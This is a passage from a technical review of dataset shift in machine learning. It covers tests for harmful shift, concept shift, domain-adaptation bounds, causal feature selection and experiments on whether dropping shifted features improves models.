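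1. On labelled rows that the model has not learned from, calculate 12 signals from its outputs, such as its highest class probability and the gap between its top two classes.
2. Fit a logistic regression that uses these signals to predict whether each of the model's answers is right.
3. Apply the regression to a second labelled sample from the training population and to the unlabelled new data. The average predicted probability in each is an estimate of accuracy.
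4. Test whether accuracy on the new data is at most m points lower. If the test is significant, declare the model suitable. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

An ordinary test for shift assumes that nothing has changed until the data show otherwise, so a small sample usually passes. Here the burden of proof is reversed, so a small sample usually gives an inconclusive result. This suits a hospital or bank that needs evidence that a model is safe to use.

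The researchers tested the filter on satellite images, microscope images of cells, and online comments. The satellite images provided nearly 29,000 experiments with a margin of zero. In about 8,400 of these, accuracy on the new data was more than 3 points lower, and the filter never declared the model suitable. It made some mistakes on smaller drops. When accuracy was more than 3 points higher, the filter declared the model suitable over 80% of the time, but it often gave no verdict on smaller improvements.

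The number of experiments makes this evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers created them by combining only 46 samples of new images with different labelled samples and three versions of the model, so the perfect record covers a limited number of distinct shifts.

The method also depends on calibration in the new data. Suppose a model's true accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, but the regression's estimate falls only from 80% to 78%. With a margin of 5 points and a large sample, the filter would wrongly pass the model. Pouget and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample of the new data from time to time and adjusting the margin by the regression's error on that sample. In this example the estimate is 8 points too high, so the margin becomes 5 − 8 = −3, and the model passes only if its estimated accuracy is at least 3 points higher than before. The new accuracy can also be measured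 directly on the labelled sample, so the adjustment is mainly useful for later batches, provided the regression's error stays about the same.

### Twelve years of hospital records

Benchmarks compare one sample with another, but a hospital needs to know whether shift measured over the years is an early sign that a model will perform worse. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, using MIMIC-IV, a database of Boston hospital records. Their data covered 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019, of which 2.9% ended in death. For each year, they trained random forests and gradient-boosted trees to predict death in hospital, then tested every model on all 12 years.

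The researchers grouped the years twice, once by how similar the patients' features were and once by how similarly the models performed. Both groupings split the years into an early and a late period, around 2014. The main cause was the hospital's switch from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the codes that record diagnoses and procedures. Models generally performed best on years from the same side of the switch as their training data. The two groupings agreed significantly in 23 of 24 tests, with p-values of 0.02 or 0.03.

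These p-values exaggerate the evidence because Fisher's exact test treats the 12 years as independent, and neighbouring years tend to be alike. In one comparison, the features changed after 2014 and the models' recall (the share of deaths they predicted) changed after 2013, which gives a p-value of 0.02. But if each had a single break at a random point in the 12 years, the two breaks would fall within a year of each other 26% of the time.

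The dates are also imprecise. The database hides exact years to protect patients, so an admission's recorded date may be off by a year. The researchers warn that this could have made the break look sharper, although grouping the data into three-year periods did not change their conclusions.

In the study, one large change in recording coincided with a change in model performance. The study did not use the shift measured in one year to forecast accuracy in the next, and with only one major break it could not test whether the method separates harmful shifts from benign ones. The hospital would have known about the new codes in advance, so a record of planned changes to forms, codes and equipment would have given an earlier warning than any statistical test.

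### Concept shift leaves no trace in the inputs

Suppose the shares of younger and older patients stay at 80% and 20%, but a new strain of the disease raises the model's error rate for older patients from 20% to 40%. The overall error rate rises from 8% to 12%, almost as much as in the first example. If the patients' features are distributed as before, the change can't be detected from the inputs, as with the swapped cat and dog labels, and the model's confidence stays the same too.

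In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, CALD missed the most damaging shifts and detected many that did little harm. The researchers created an extreme shift by swapping the class labels in the test data and leaving the features alone. Accuracy fell by between 52 and 98 points on ten data sets, but on nine of them CALD's AUC for detecting the change stayed within 0.03 of its no-shift value. On the tenth, their way of drawing the test rows had also slightly changed the features. They also changed how common each class was, which had little effect on accuracy, but CALD detected this strongly in seven of the ten data sets.

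Concept shift appears to be common. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who developed the WhyShift framework, as showing that concept shift was the main cause of lost performance across a wide range of real shifts. That evidence covers only cases where performance fell, so it does not show what proportion of all shifts are concept shifts. The MIMIC-IV study found that the link between some groups of codes and death changed over time. Natural splits of the data, such as by hospital or sex, may also change how the outcome depends on the features, so benchmark results for "covariate shift" often involve some concept shift too.

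Finding concept shift requires labels from the new data. Lyu and colleagues propose a method, SGShift, that identifies the features responsible. It keeps the existing model and adds a correction:

new prediction = old prediction + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + …

For a yes-or-no outcome, the predictions are log-odds. The method fits the correction to labelled test cases and penalises the total size of the δ values, which sets most of them to zero. If a feature's δ is not zero, its relation to the outcome seems to have changed. Suppose respiratory failure added 2 to the log-odds of a hospital stay in the old model, and its δ is −0.8. It now adds 1.2, so it multiplies the odds by 3.3 instead of 7.4. The researchers found a change in this direction in real COVID-19 data after the Omicron variant appeared.

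If the correction has the right form and only a few features have changed, its squared error is at most on the order of a × ln(K)/n, where a is the number of changed features, K the number of candidates and n the number of labelled test cases. Doubling the candidates from 200 to 400 raises this bound by only 13%, so a modest labelled sample can be enough even when there are many candidates. But correlated features can produce false discoveries, and the old model's flaws can look like concept shift. The paper offers two variants to deal with these problems. One compares each feature with a synthetic copy that has no link to the outcome, and the other fits a shared correction to the training and test data before looking for changes.

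### Crossing shift with importance

A large shift in a feature that the model barely uses can do little harm. To find the harmful shifts, an analyst can multiply each feature's shift by that feature's effect on the predictions, as when setting the corrected filter's minimum shifts. The table does this for a linear model that predicts the length of a hospital stay.

| Feature | Shift (standard deviations) | Effect of one standard deviation (days) | Change in average prediction (days) |
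|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from home | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Kidney blood test | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Age | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Earlier admissions | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |

A shift filter would flag distance from home first, although distance has almost no effect on the predictions. The blood test deserves attention first, and age matters more than distance even though it shifts much less.

For other models, the analyst can use SHAP values, which split the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. Lyu and colleagues describe a method by Mougan and colleagues that compares the distributions of these values in the training and test data. Comparing whole distributions also reveals changes that don't affect a feature's average contribution. When features are strongly correlated, it is safer to add up their contributions.

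A change in predictions is not necessarily an error. If the new patients really have worse kidneys, longer predicted stays may be correct. If the laboratory has recalibrated its equipment, they are wrong. A full check therefore has four steps:

1. Measure each feature's shift, with an allowance for sampling error.
2. Compare the feature's contributions to the predictions in the training and test data.
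3. If the contributions have changed noticeably, look for a change in recording. Then divide held-out labelled cases into ranges of the feature, calculate the model's error rate in each, and weight these rates by the shares in the test data.
4. For the most important features, label some test cases and compare the error rates with the old ones, even if the feature has not shifted.

The third step gives the estimate of 12.5% in the first example. With 1,000 held-out patients, 200 of them older, the 95% interval for the increase in error runs from 2.8 to 6.2 points. If the user's margin is 3 points, the shift is probably harmful, but the analyst would need more labelled cases to confirm it. The estimate assumes that test patients in each age range are otherwise like the training patients in that range. If the older test patients are also sicker than the older training patients, the analyst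 must weight by age and illness together.

The fourth step covers concept shift. In the new-strain example, labels for 100 older patients would show about 40 errors instead of the expected 20, a difference of five standard errors. Random sampling within each age group matters because doctors often confirm the outcome first for the patients who worry them most, and the model's error rate on those patients may be unusual.

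## When dropping a shifted feature helps in theory

Whether dropping a shifted feature lowers a model's error depends on what caused the shift. An example with two features is simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose the length of a hospital stay, measured relative to the average, depends on a patient's frailty, x₁, and a blood test, x₂:

y = x₁ + x₂ + noise

In the training data, the features and the noise are independent, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With a large training sample, the fitted model predicts x₁ + x₂, and its mean squared error is 1, the variance of the noise. If the analyst drops x₂ and refits, the model predicts x₁ and its error rises to 2, because the variation in x₂ adds to the noise.

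### A real rise in the feature

Suppose the new patients are sicker, so their blood test results average 2 instead of 0, and each unit still adds the same amount to the stay. The full model is off only by the noise, so its mean squared error remains 1. The model without x₂ is off by x₂ plus the noise, which has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2. Its mean squared error is the square of that mean plus the variance, or 4 + 2 = 6.

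With both features in the model, this is covariate shift, because patients with the same frailty and blood test stay as long as before. Dropping x₂ turns it into concept shift, because the average stay for a patient of given frailty has risen from x₁ to x₁ + 2. For a rise of δ, the error is 1 with both features and 2 + δ² without x₂, so dropping x₂ adds more error as the shift grows.

Dropping a shifted feature can help when the training sample is small. Suppose the true coefficient of x₂ is β instead of 1, and the analyst estimates it from n rows. Estimation error in the coefficient adds about (1 + δ²)/n to the full model's error, while dropping x₂ adds β²(1 + δ²). Dropping x₂ therefore helps only if β is smaller than the coefficient's standard error, 1/√n. The factor 1 + δ² cancels in this comparison, so the size of the shift gives no reason to drop a feature that was worth including without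 the shift.

### A change in recording

Now suppose the patients are the same as before, but new laboratory equipment adds 2 to every result. The full model predicts a stay 2 units too long for everyone, so its error is 1 + 2² = 5. The model without x₂ doesn't use the faulty readings, so its error stays at 2. An analyst who knew the offset could subtract it and bring the full model's error back to 1.

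For an offset of δ, the errors are 1 + δ² and 2, so dropping wins if the offset exceeds one standard deviation. The break-even point is lower if x₁ can stand in for x₂. When the features have a correlation of ρ, the best prediction of x₂ from x₁ is ρx₁, which leaves a variance of 1 − ρ². The refitted model predicts (1 + ρ)x₁, and its error is 1 + (1 − ρ²). Dropping now wins if δ² is greater than 1 − ρ², so the offset must exceed

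√(1 − ρ²) standard deviations

At a correlation of 0.9, the break-even offset is 0.44. With more features, the share of x₂'s variance that the others explain replaces ρ². The coefficient of x₂ does not affect the break-even point, because it scales the damage from the offset and the loss from dropping x₂ by the same factor.

If the laboratory stops reporting the test and software fills in the training mean, the full model's prediction is just x₁, and its error is 2. Dropping x₂ doesn't change the error if the features are independent, but lowers it to 1.19 if their correlation is 0.9, because the refitted model gives x₁ more weight.

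### A change in the feature's effect

In the third case, x₂ keeps its distribution, but a new treatment reduces its effect on the stay from 1 to b. The full model still uses a coefficient of 1, so its predictions are off by (b − 1)x₂ plus the noise, and its error is 1 + (1 − b)². The model without x₂ is off by bx₂ plus the noise, so its error is 1 + b². Dropping x₂ gives a lower error when b² < (1 − b)², or when b is below one half. For example, dropping x₂ lowers the error from 2 to 1 if the effect disappears, but raises it from 1.04 to 1.64 if the effect falls only to 0.8.

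Correlation between the features does not change this break-even point, but it shrinks the gap between the two models' errors. The full model's error minus the smaller model's is (1 − ρ²)(1 − 2b), so at a correlation of 0.9 the gap is about a fifth of its size for independent features.

| What changed | Error with x₂ | Error without x₂ | When dropping helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values rose by δ | 1 | 2 + δ² | Never |
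| Recorded values rose by δ | 1 + δ² | 2 | δ above 1 |
| Effect fell from 1 to b | 1 + (1 − b)² | 1 + b² | b below ½ |

### What a shift filter can tell apart

A shift filter cannot distinguish the first two cases, because in both the recorded x₂ has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 in the test data, and x₁ is unchanged and independent of it. The PSI, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, adversarial validation and conditional tests would give the same results in both cases. The full model's predictions also have the same distribution in both, so monitoring them would not distinguish the cases either. In the third case, the inputs have not changed, so no test on x₂ can reveal the problem.

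A few labels are enough to distinguish the first two possibilities. The full model's average error is 0 if the rise is real and +2 units if it is a recording fault. With ten labelled patients, the standard error of that average is 0.32, so the two values are more than six standard errors apart.

Without labels, the analyst has to estimate the probability q that the shift comes from a recording fault. The expected error is 1 + qδ² with the feature and 2 + (1 − q)δ² without it, so dropping is better only if q exceeds ½ + 1/(2δ²). For a shift of 2 standard deviations, this threshold is 62.5%. For a shift of less than 1 standard deviation, keeping the feature is better even if a fault is certain. Dropping every flagged feature means treating real changes as faults too.

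The mistake raises the error most when several features shift together. Suppose frailty and the blood test have a correlation of 0.9, and the new patients are frailer by 2 standard deviations, which raises their average blood test by 1.8. A filter flags both features. Keeping both gives an error of 1. Dropping only the blood test gives 1.19, the same as in training, because the relation between the two features has not changed. Dropping both leaves a constant prediction with an error of 19.2.

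### The domain-adaptation bound

Domain adaptation is the study of models that learn from one population, the source, and make predictions for another, the target. Its best-known result limits how much worse a classifier can do on the target, which here is the test data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for every classifier h in a given class, such as all linear classifiers,

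test error of h ≤ training error of h + ½d + λ

Here d is the divergence between the training and test inputs. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the two disagree on training cases and how often they disagree on test cases. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of training and test error that any single classifier in the class can achieve, so no choice of h can lower it.

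To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. If h is wrong on a test case, then either h* is wrong there too or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the test data is at most ½d above the rate on the training data. On the training data, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their training errors. Adding these parts gives the bound.

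The bound seems to justify shift filters, because removing shifted features reduces the divergence d. The researchers estimate d from the error of an adversarial validation classifier, which needs only unlabelled data. But the numerical guarantee is weak in small samples. For a linear classifier with 20 features and 10,000 unlabelled rows from each population, the bound's allowance for sampling error is 0.82, and no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing the allowance to 0.10 takes about a million rows.

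### Why a smaller divergence can mean a larger error

Removing a feature usually raises the other two terms, training error and λ. It can't lower λ or the best achievable training error, because an analyst who has all the features can still use a model that ignores some of them. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, prove that the divergence falls or stays the same while λ rises or stays the same. A shift filter measures only the divergence, so it doesn't detect increases in the other two terms.

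The hospital example shows how dropping x₂ affects λ, using squared error instead of classification error. When the blood test really rises by 2, the model x₁ + x₂ has an error of 1 in both samples, so λ is 2. Without x₂, the best compromise is x₁ + 1, which has an error of 3 in each sample, so λ is 6. When the rise is a recording fault, dropping x₂ raises λ from 3 to 4. The training error and the divergence are the same in both cases, so the difference in λ can't be detected without test labels.

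An early experiment shows that a low divergence guarantees little. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues took a program that labels words by part of speech and adapted it from financial news to biomedical abstracts. They compared the original three million features with two ways of compressing them to 200. One used random combinations of the features, and the other, structural correspondence learning, used how words occur alongside a set of words common in both kinds of text. The distance in the table runs from 0 to 2.

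| Features | Training loss | Distance between the texts | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random combinations | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Both compressions removed nearly all the measurable difference between the two kinds of text. One more than doubled the test error and the other reduced it, because only the one that reduced it kept the information needed for the task.

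Newer bounds can mislead in the same way. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* gives one that also covers regression. Its covariate term is the average distance between matched training and test inputs, multiplied by the steepest slope of the model. Its concept term is the average difference between the outcomes of matched cases. For a real rise of 2 in the blood test, with absolute error as the loss, the bound for the full model is 0.80 + 2.83 + 2 = 5.63. Without x₂ it is 1.13 + 0 + 2 = 3.13. Dropping the feature lowers the bound but raises the actual error from 0.80 to 2.10, so an analyst who chose features by minimising the bound would wrongly drop x₂.

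The concept term in this example is 2 even with both features in the model, although the relation between features and outcome has not changed, because the matched patients have different blood tests and therefore different stays. The same effect may contribute to the paper's main finding on tabular data. The researchers trained a model to predict the stability of enzymes from 60 families and tested it on 120 others. They attribute its failure to a large concept shift between families, but some of the shift they measured may come from unequal matches like these. Their estimate also counts noise in the outcomes as shift, so in the hospital example it would be about 1.13 even with no shift.

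### The limits of unlabelled data

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that a better choice of method would not remove the difficulty. In one of their examples, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The training data occupy the odd positions and are all labeled 0, while the test data occupy the even positions and are all labeled 1. Because no input appears in both samples, the same labeling rule can hold for both, as covariate shift requires. When the points are closely spaced, threshold classifiers can barely tell the samples apart, yet a threshold that is perfect on the training data is wrong on nearly every test case.

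They conclude that covariate shift combined with either a small divergence or a small λ does not guarantee success for any method without test labels. They also construct pairs of problems that look identical without test labels, where weighting the training cases to resemble the test data greatly helps in one problem and does great harm in the other. The real rise and the recording fault are the same kind of pair for feature removal.

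### The information-loss objection

Johansson and colleagues object that the usual bound takes the features as given, so it does not show what an analyst loses by choosing fewer of them. Their example has two features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a label that is 1 when the second feature is positive. The features always have opposite signs in the training data and the same sign in the test data.

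An analyst who keeps only one feature cannot tell which is better. Each feature has the same distribution in the training and test samples, so the divergence is zero for both. Each also allows perfect predictions in training, because a negative first feature always goes with a positive second one. On the test data, the rule based on the second feature is always right, and the rule based on the first is always wrong. A test of correlations would show that something had changed, but not which feature to keep.

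The cause is the same as in the hospital example. After an analyst drops a feature, the average outcome given the remaining features depends on the dropped feature's distribution, so it changes if that distribution does. Johansson and colleagues therefore derive a different bound, with a term for the extra information lost in the test data. When the blood test really rises by 2, the model without it has an error of 2 on training patients and 6 on test patients of the same frailty. The information-loss term is the difference, 4. The term is zero if the dropped feature keeps the same distribution given the remaining ones, as when higher frailty fully explained the higher blood tests. Otherwise, measuring it requires test labels.

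They also argue that matching distributions is stricter than necessary. If the training data already cover every kind of test case, a good model need not do worse just because some kinds are more common in one dataset than the other. They tested this with a network trained to recognise handwritten digits using features that don't reveal whether an image came from the training or test data. They kept all ten digits in the training data and removed more and more of them from the test data. The network did steadily worse, although it had seen labelled examples of every remaining digit.

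Forcing the samples to match is particularly harmful when the outcome has become more or less common. Suppose 10% of training patients and 50% of test patients have a disease. If the chosen features have the same distribution in both samples, any classifier will predict the disease equally often in both, so its error rates on the two samples must add up to at least 40 percentage points. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general lower limit on this sum, which is only about 7 points here but also applies to features that match imperfectly. A filter that removes shifted features will tend to remove the best evidence of the disease, because symptoms become more common when a disease spreads.

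### Keeping features with a stable relation to the outcome

The causal approach selects features whose relation to the outcome is stable, whether or not their values have shifted. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, assume that covariate shift holds for some subset of the features, meaning that the outcome has the same distribution given that subset in every population. They call this subset an invariant set.

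The direct causes of the outcome are a natural choice of features to keep. If a shift doesn't change the mechanism that produces the outcome, the outcome still depends on its direct causes in the same way, even if other variables change. Effects of the outcome are less reliable. For example, doctors order more tests for severely ill patients, but hospitals differ in how readily their doctors order them, so the same number of tests can indicate different levels of severity.

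Suppose the severity of an illness is y = x + noise, where x is a cause, and the number of tests is z = γy + noise. The cause and both noise terms have a variance of 1, and γ is 1 at the training hospital. Predicting severity from x alone gives a mean squared error of 1 at any hospital. If the model also uses z, the best prediction at the training hospital is (x + z)/2, which halves the error there to 0.5. At a hospital with γ = 0, where the number of tests is unrelated to severity, this model's error is 1.5. At γ = −1 it is 3.5. A filter that only compares the distribution of z between hospitals would still keep z in this case, because that distribution is the same as in training. The model with z is better than the model without it only when γ is between 0.38 and 2.62.

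Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that using only the invariant set gives the lowest worst-case error over all test populations in which the stable relation holds. They show that for effects like z, using only that set also gives lower average error if γ varies around zero. If γ varies around another value, this holds only when the variation is large enough. In the example with an average γ of 1, the larger model's expected error is 0.5 plus half the variance of γ, so keeping z lowers the expected error if γ has a standard deviation below 1.

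Finding an invariant set requires labelled data from several populations, such as different hospitals. The researchers fit a model to each possible subset of features and accept the subsets whose model errors have the same distribution in every population. With 20 features there are more than a million subsets, so they also offer a faster search that doesn't try them all. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no test with a score equal to the average loss plus a penalty for variation between populations. No such method can confirm from the training data that a relation will remain stable in the test population.

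In the hospital example, a strict invariance rule would correctly keep the blood test when its values really rise, because the test's relation to the stay is unchanged. It would also drop the test after a recording offset of 2. But it would drop the test even after an offset of 0.1. Dropping it raises the error from 1 to 2, whereas keeping it would have added only 0.01. The rule protects against the worst possible change, which may be much worse than the one that occurred.

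It also fails when the true causes are missing from the table. *Causal Information Splitting*, by Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues, studies data that contain only proxies, which are imperfect signs of hidden causes and effects. No set of proxies is then fully invariant, but some are still worth keeping. Suppose a hidden infection u lengthens the stay, so that y = u + noise, and the only feature is a blood marker v = u + noise, again with all variances equal to 1. The fitted model predicts v/2. If infections become more severe by 2 units, the average stay for a given marker value rises by 1, so the relation is unstable and a strict rule would reject the marker. But keeping it gives an error of 2.5, compared with 6 for dropping it. The paper recommends keeping proxies for hidden causes and avoiding proxies for effects whose link to the outcome may change. For proxies that reflect both, its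 method tries to extract the stable part.

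## Experiments on dropping features

Few experiments test a shift filter directly. In most, researchers keep the features they believe cause the outcome, use a sparse model to select a few, or remove those that a person judges irrelevant. These experiments can show whether a model with fewer features performs better on new data, but not whether the size of a feature's shift is a good reason to drop it.

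### Features chosen by their shift

The most direct test comes from *Adversarial Validation Approach to Concept Drift Problem in User Targeting Automation Systems* (Pan, Pham and colleagues, 2020), a study of MaLTA, Uber's system for choosing which users should receive a promotion or advertisement. The researchers used adversarial validation to remove, in rounds, the features that best distinguished training data from test data, then trained the targeting model on the remaining features.

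The data were four snapshots of Uber's active riders in the Asia-Pacific region between November 2019 and February 2020, each with 309 features. The researchers trained on the first snapshot and tested on the other three. The filter removed 28 features when it used boosted trees as its classifier, and the average test AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.642.

They repeated the experiment on seven public data sets from AutoML3, a 2018 competition on data that drift over time. One had no detectable shift, and the filter left its score unchanged. In the other six, a classifier could separate training rows from test rows with an AUC between 0.98 and 1.00. The table shows how much three versions of the filter and two methods that keep every feature each changed the test AUC compared with ordinary training.

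| Method | Six public data sets, average | Six public data sets, range | Uber's data, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with a decision tree | +0.020 | +0.008 to +0.027 | +0.004 |
| Filter with a random forest | +0.021 | +0.003 to +0.037 | +0.004 |
| Filter with boosted trees | −0.008 | −0.116 to +0.029 | +0.022 |
| Weighting training rows to resemble the test data | −0.029 | −0.045 to −0.017 | +0.005 |
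| Choosing validation rows that resemble the test data | −0.012 | −0.024 to −0.002 | 0.000 |

The filters that used a decision tree or a random forest improved the score on all six public data sets, which is the best evidence for shift filters. But the version that did best on Uber's data lowered the AUC on one public data set from 0.641 to 0.524, which is little better than guessing. An analyst without test labels would not know which version to trust.

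Pan and colleagues suggest that missing values explain the difference. At Uber, 304 of the 309 features had some missing values. Boosted trees handle missing values directly, but the researchers had to replace them with zeros for the other two classifiers, which may have hidden some of the drift. This could explain why boosted trees did better at Uber, but not why they did so badly on a public data set with few missing values.

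The gain at Uber may also have had little to do with shift. Dropping the 28 features raised the validation AUC from 0.653 to 0.693. The validation rows came from the same snapshot as the training rows, so a shift between snapshots can't explain that improvement. The gap between validation and test AUC grew from 0.033 to 0.050. The full model's validation score varied far more from run to run, with a 95% interval of ±0.009, against ±0.0004 after filtering. This suggests that the full model was hard to train reliably, and that removing features helped mainly by making training easier.

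The paper doesn't list the 28 features. Seven of the 309 were dates or times, which an analyst should remove before looking for shift. The researchers also didn't try dropping 28 features at random, which would have shown whether choosing the shifted ones mattered.

No later study appears to have repeated this comparison. In *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021) objected that Uber's method loses information when it drops features. They used adversarial validation to select rows instead, and did not test feature removal. On loans from Lending Club, an online lender, their best version raised the test AUC from 0.724 to 0.733. They chose that version by comparing the test scores of 20 cut-offs, so the reported gain is probably a little too high.

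Competition write-ups also give a few scores with and without particular columns. *What worked and by how much* describes late entries to a fraud-detection contest on Kaggle, a site for prediction competitions. The data had 590,000 training and 500,000 test transactions, according to *first tabular kaggle competition*, by the same blogger. Kaggle scores each entry on two separate parts of the test data, called public and private.

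| Step | Public AUC | Private AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All columns | 0.9384 | 0.9096 |
| Without 200 redundant columns | 0.9377 | 0.9107 |
| Also without the time and transaction number | 0.9374 | 0.9109 |

Any shift filter would flag columns like the time and transaction number. Removing these two changed the score by at most 0.0003, down on one part of the test data and up on the other, so it made no clear difference. Removing such columns is not always harmless, though, as Hendel's mortgage data showed. The blogger later transformed and combined features instead of removing them, which raised the private AUC to 0.9223.

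### Features chosen by human judgement

The largest improvement from removing features comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which trained a classifier on the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

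The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often tell what such a feature responds to. The researchers found 67 features that strongly affected the classifier's accuracy, read the passages that activated each one, and judged 55 of them, many of which responded to gender, to be irrelevant to a person's profession. They set these 55 features to zero and, in a further version, also retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

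On the test data, the original classifier's answer matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and the person's gender 87.4% of the time. Let a be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and c its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. The two groups are equally large, so

(a + c)/2 = 0.619 and (a + 1 − c)/2 = 0.874

which gives a = 99.3% and c = 24.5%. The same calculation for the other classifiers gives the last two columns of the table.

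| Classifier | All test cases | Male professors and female nurses | Female professors and male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

Removing the features made the classifier worse on people who resembled the training data and much better on the rest. Without retraining, removal therefore helps overall only if female professors and male nurses make up more than about 10% of the test data. With retraining, the threshold is about 6%.

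A shift filter would probably have kept gender. If the training data had equal numbers of professors and nurses, half the people in both the training and test data were women. Adversarial validation could have detected that male nurses appeared only in the test data, but it could not have shown that words about gender were more responsible than words about nursing. The researchers could choose which words to remove because they knew they wanted to predict profession.

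People's judgement worked about as well as selecting features with gender labels from the test data. Removing the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced data also gave an accuracy of 88.5%. Accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 62.9% with this method, compared with 76.0% when people chose the features.

A later post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, argues that the task is too easy to show the value of this method, which Marks and colleagues call SHIFT. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, then training an ordinary classifier on the biased data, gave 93.7% accuracy when the classifier used an early layer of the language model, but only 86.5% when it used the layer from the original experiment.

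The post also divides the 55 features into two sets. Ten came from the layer where the model first converts words into numbers, so they could represent little beyond individual words. Removing only these ten gave an accuracy of 85.6%, and removing only the other 45 gave 84%. Accuracy in the worst group was 72.3% after removing the ten and 58.5% after removing the 45. Most of the benefit could therefore come from removing information about particular words.

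A commenter on the post agreed that deleting words works as well on this task, but said the analyst must already know about the problem to do it. Inspecting the features can reveal an unwanted signal nobody suspected. The post mentions promising follow-up studies on harder data sets, but describes those settings as artificial too. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same biographies to test a method that finds the features with a sparse linear classifier. The method needs fewer features and less computing time than SHIFT, but another result on this task can't address the objection that the task is too easy.

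Removing a single feature had a much smaller effect in a medical text classifier. In *Red Flag/Blue Flag visualization of a common CNN for text classification*, Del Gaizo, Obeid and colleagues (2023) trained a network on surgeons' notes to recognise surgical accidents involving devices or instruments. The network had 144 learned filters, each of which detects a certain kind of word or phrase. One responded to "mandible". This word appeared almost only in notes without an accident in the training data, but was slightly more common in notes with an accident in the validation data. Removing the filter raised the AUC on held-out notes from 0.839 to 0.843.

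This gain could easily be luck. The held-out set contained about a tenth of the 840 notes with an accident and a tenth of the 6,800 without, which makes roughly 57,000 pairs of one note from each group. An AUC gain of 0.004 means about 230 more of those pairs were in the right order. A single accident note moving past a third of the notes without one would produce that gain. The standard error of the AUC itself is about 0.028. The researchers also chose the best of ten runs for this test, and the average AUC across the ten was 0.78.

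Del Gaizo and colleagues describe the difference between training and validation notes as distribution drift, but it is more likely to be overfitting because they divided the patients at random rather than by date of operation. They also needed validation labels to find the difference, and a shift filter would not have those labels.

### Features chosen for a causal or stable relation

In theory, models should predict more reliably in new settings if they use only the causes of the outcome. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 tasks with tabular data about health, work, education, benefits and politics. Each task had several domains, such as different racial groups. The researchers trained models in some domains and tested them in others.

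For each task, the researchers sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. Of the 25 features in the diabetes task, they counted four as clearly causal, including education and past smoking. A wider group of 17 "arguably causal" features included these four and others such as obesity and diet, which may affect diabetes but may also change because of it. Another six, including high blood pressure and heart disease, were anti-causal, meaning that diabetes affects them.

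In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, both in the training domains and in new ones. The wider causal group came next, and the strictly causal features did worst. In seven tasks, models with only the strictly causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone.

Models with only causal features also lost significantly more accuracy than models with all the features when moved to a new domain in seven tasks. They lost less in just one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal model gave everyone the same prediction.

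The strictly causal selections were often very small. For hospital deaths, the researchers kept five of 7,491 features, so the result mixes the effect of causal selection with the effect of discarding nearly all the features. The wider group is a fairer test because it included 1,445 features for that task and 17 of 25 for diabetes. It never beat the full set, although the drop in accuracy between domains was about the same for both sets in 15 tasks.

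The results for anti-causal features are harder to reconcile with the theory. In the five tasks that had such features, using them alone predicted no better than a constant in the training domains, and in two of the tasks it did extremely badly in new domains. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks. Their relation to the outcome may have changed between domains, but not enough to outweigh the information they added.

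Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random subsets of features for each task to see whether any of them beat the full set in new domains. Subsets clearly did so in only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. All of those subsets lacked the feature for the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. The researchers could not explain this. The skill almost certainly affects whether a student gets the answer right, so a rule of keeping causal features would have kept this feature, even though dropping it worked better.

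Random subsets are more informative for small tables than for large ones. A task on lead exposure in children had seven features and so only 127 possible subsets, nearly all of which 500 draws could cover. With thousands of features, 500 draws cover almost none of the possible subsets. A random subset also usually drops useful features along with any harmful ones, whereas a good filter would remove only the latter.

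On the eight tasks with enough training domains, causal methods that learn stable relations did no better than ordinary models using the wider causal group of features. Programs that search data for causes usually found none, and when they did find some, the features they chose never outperformed that group.

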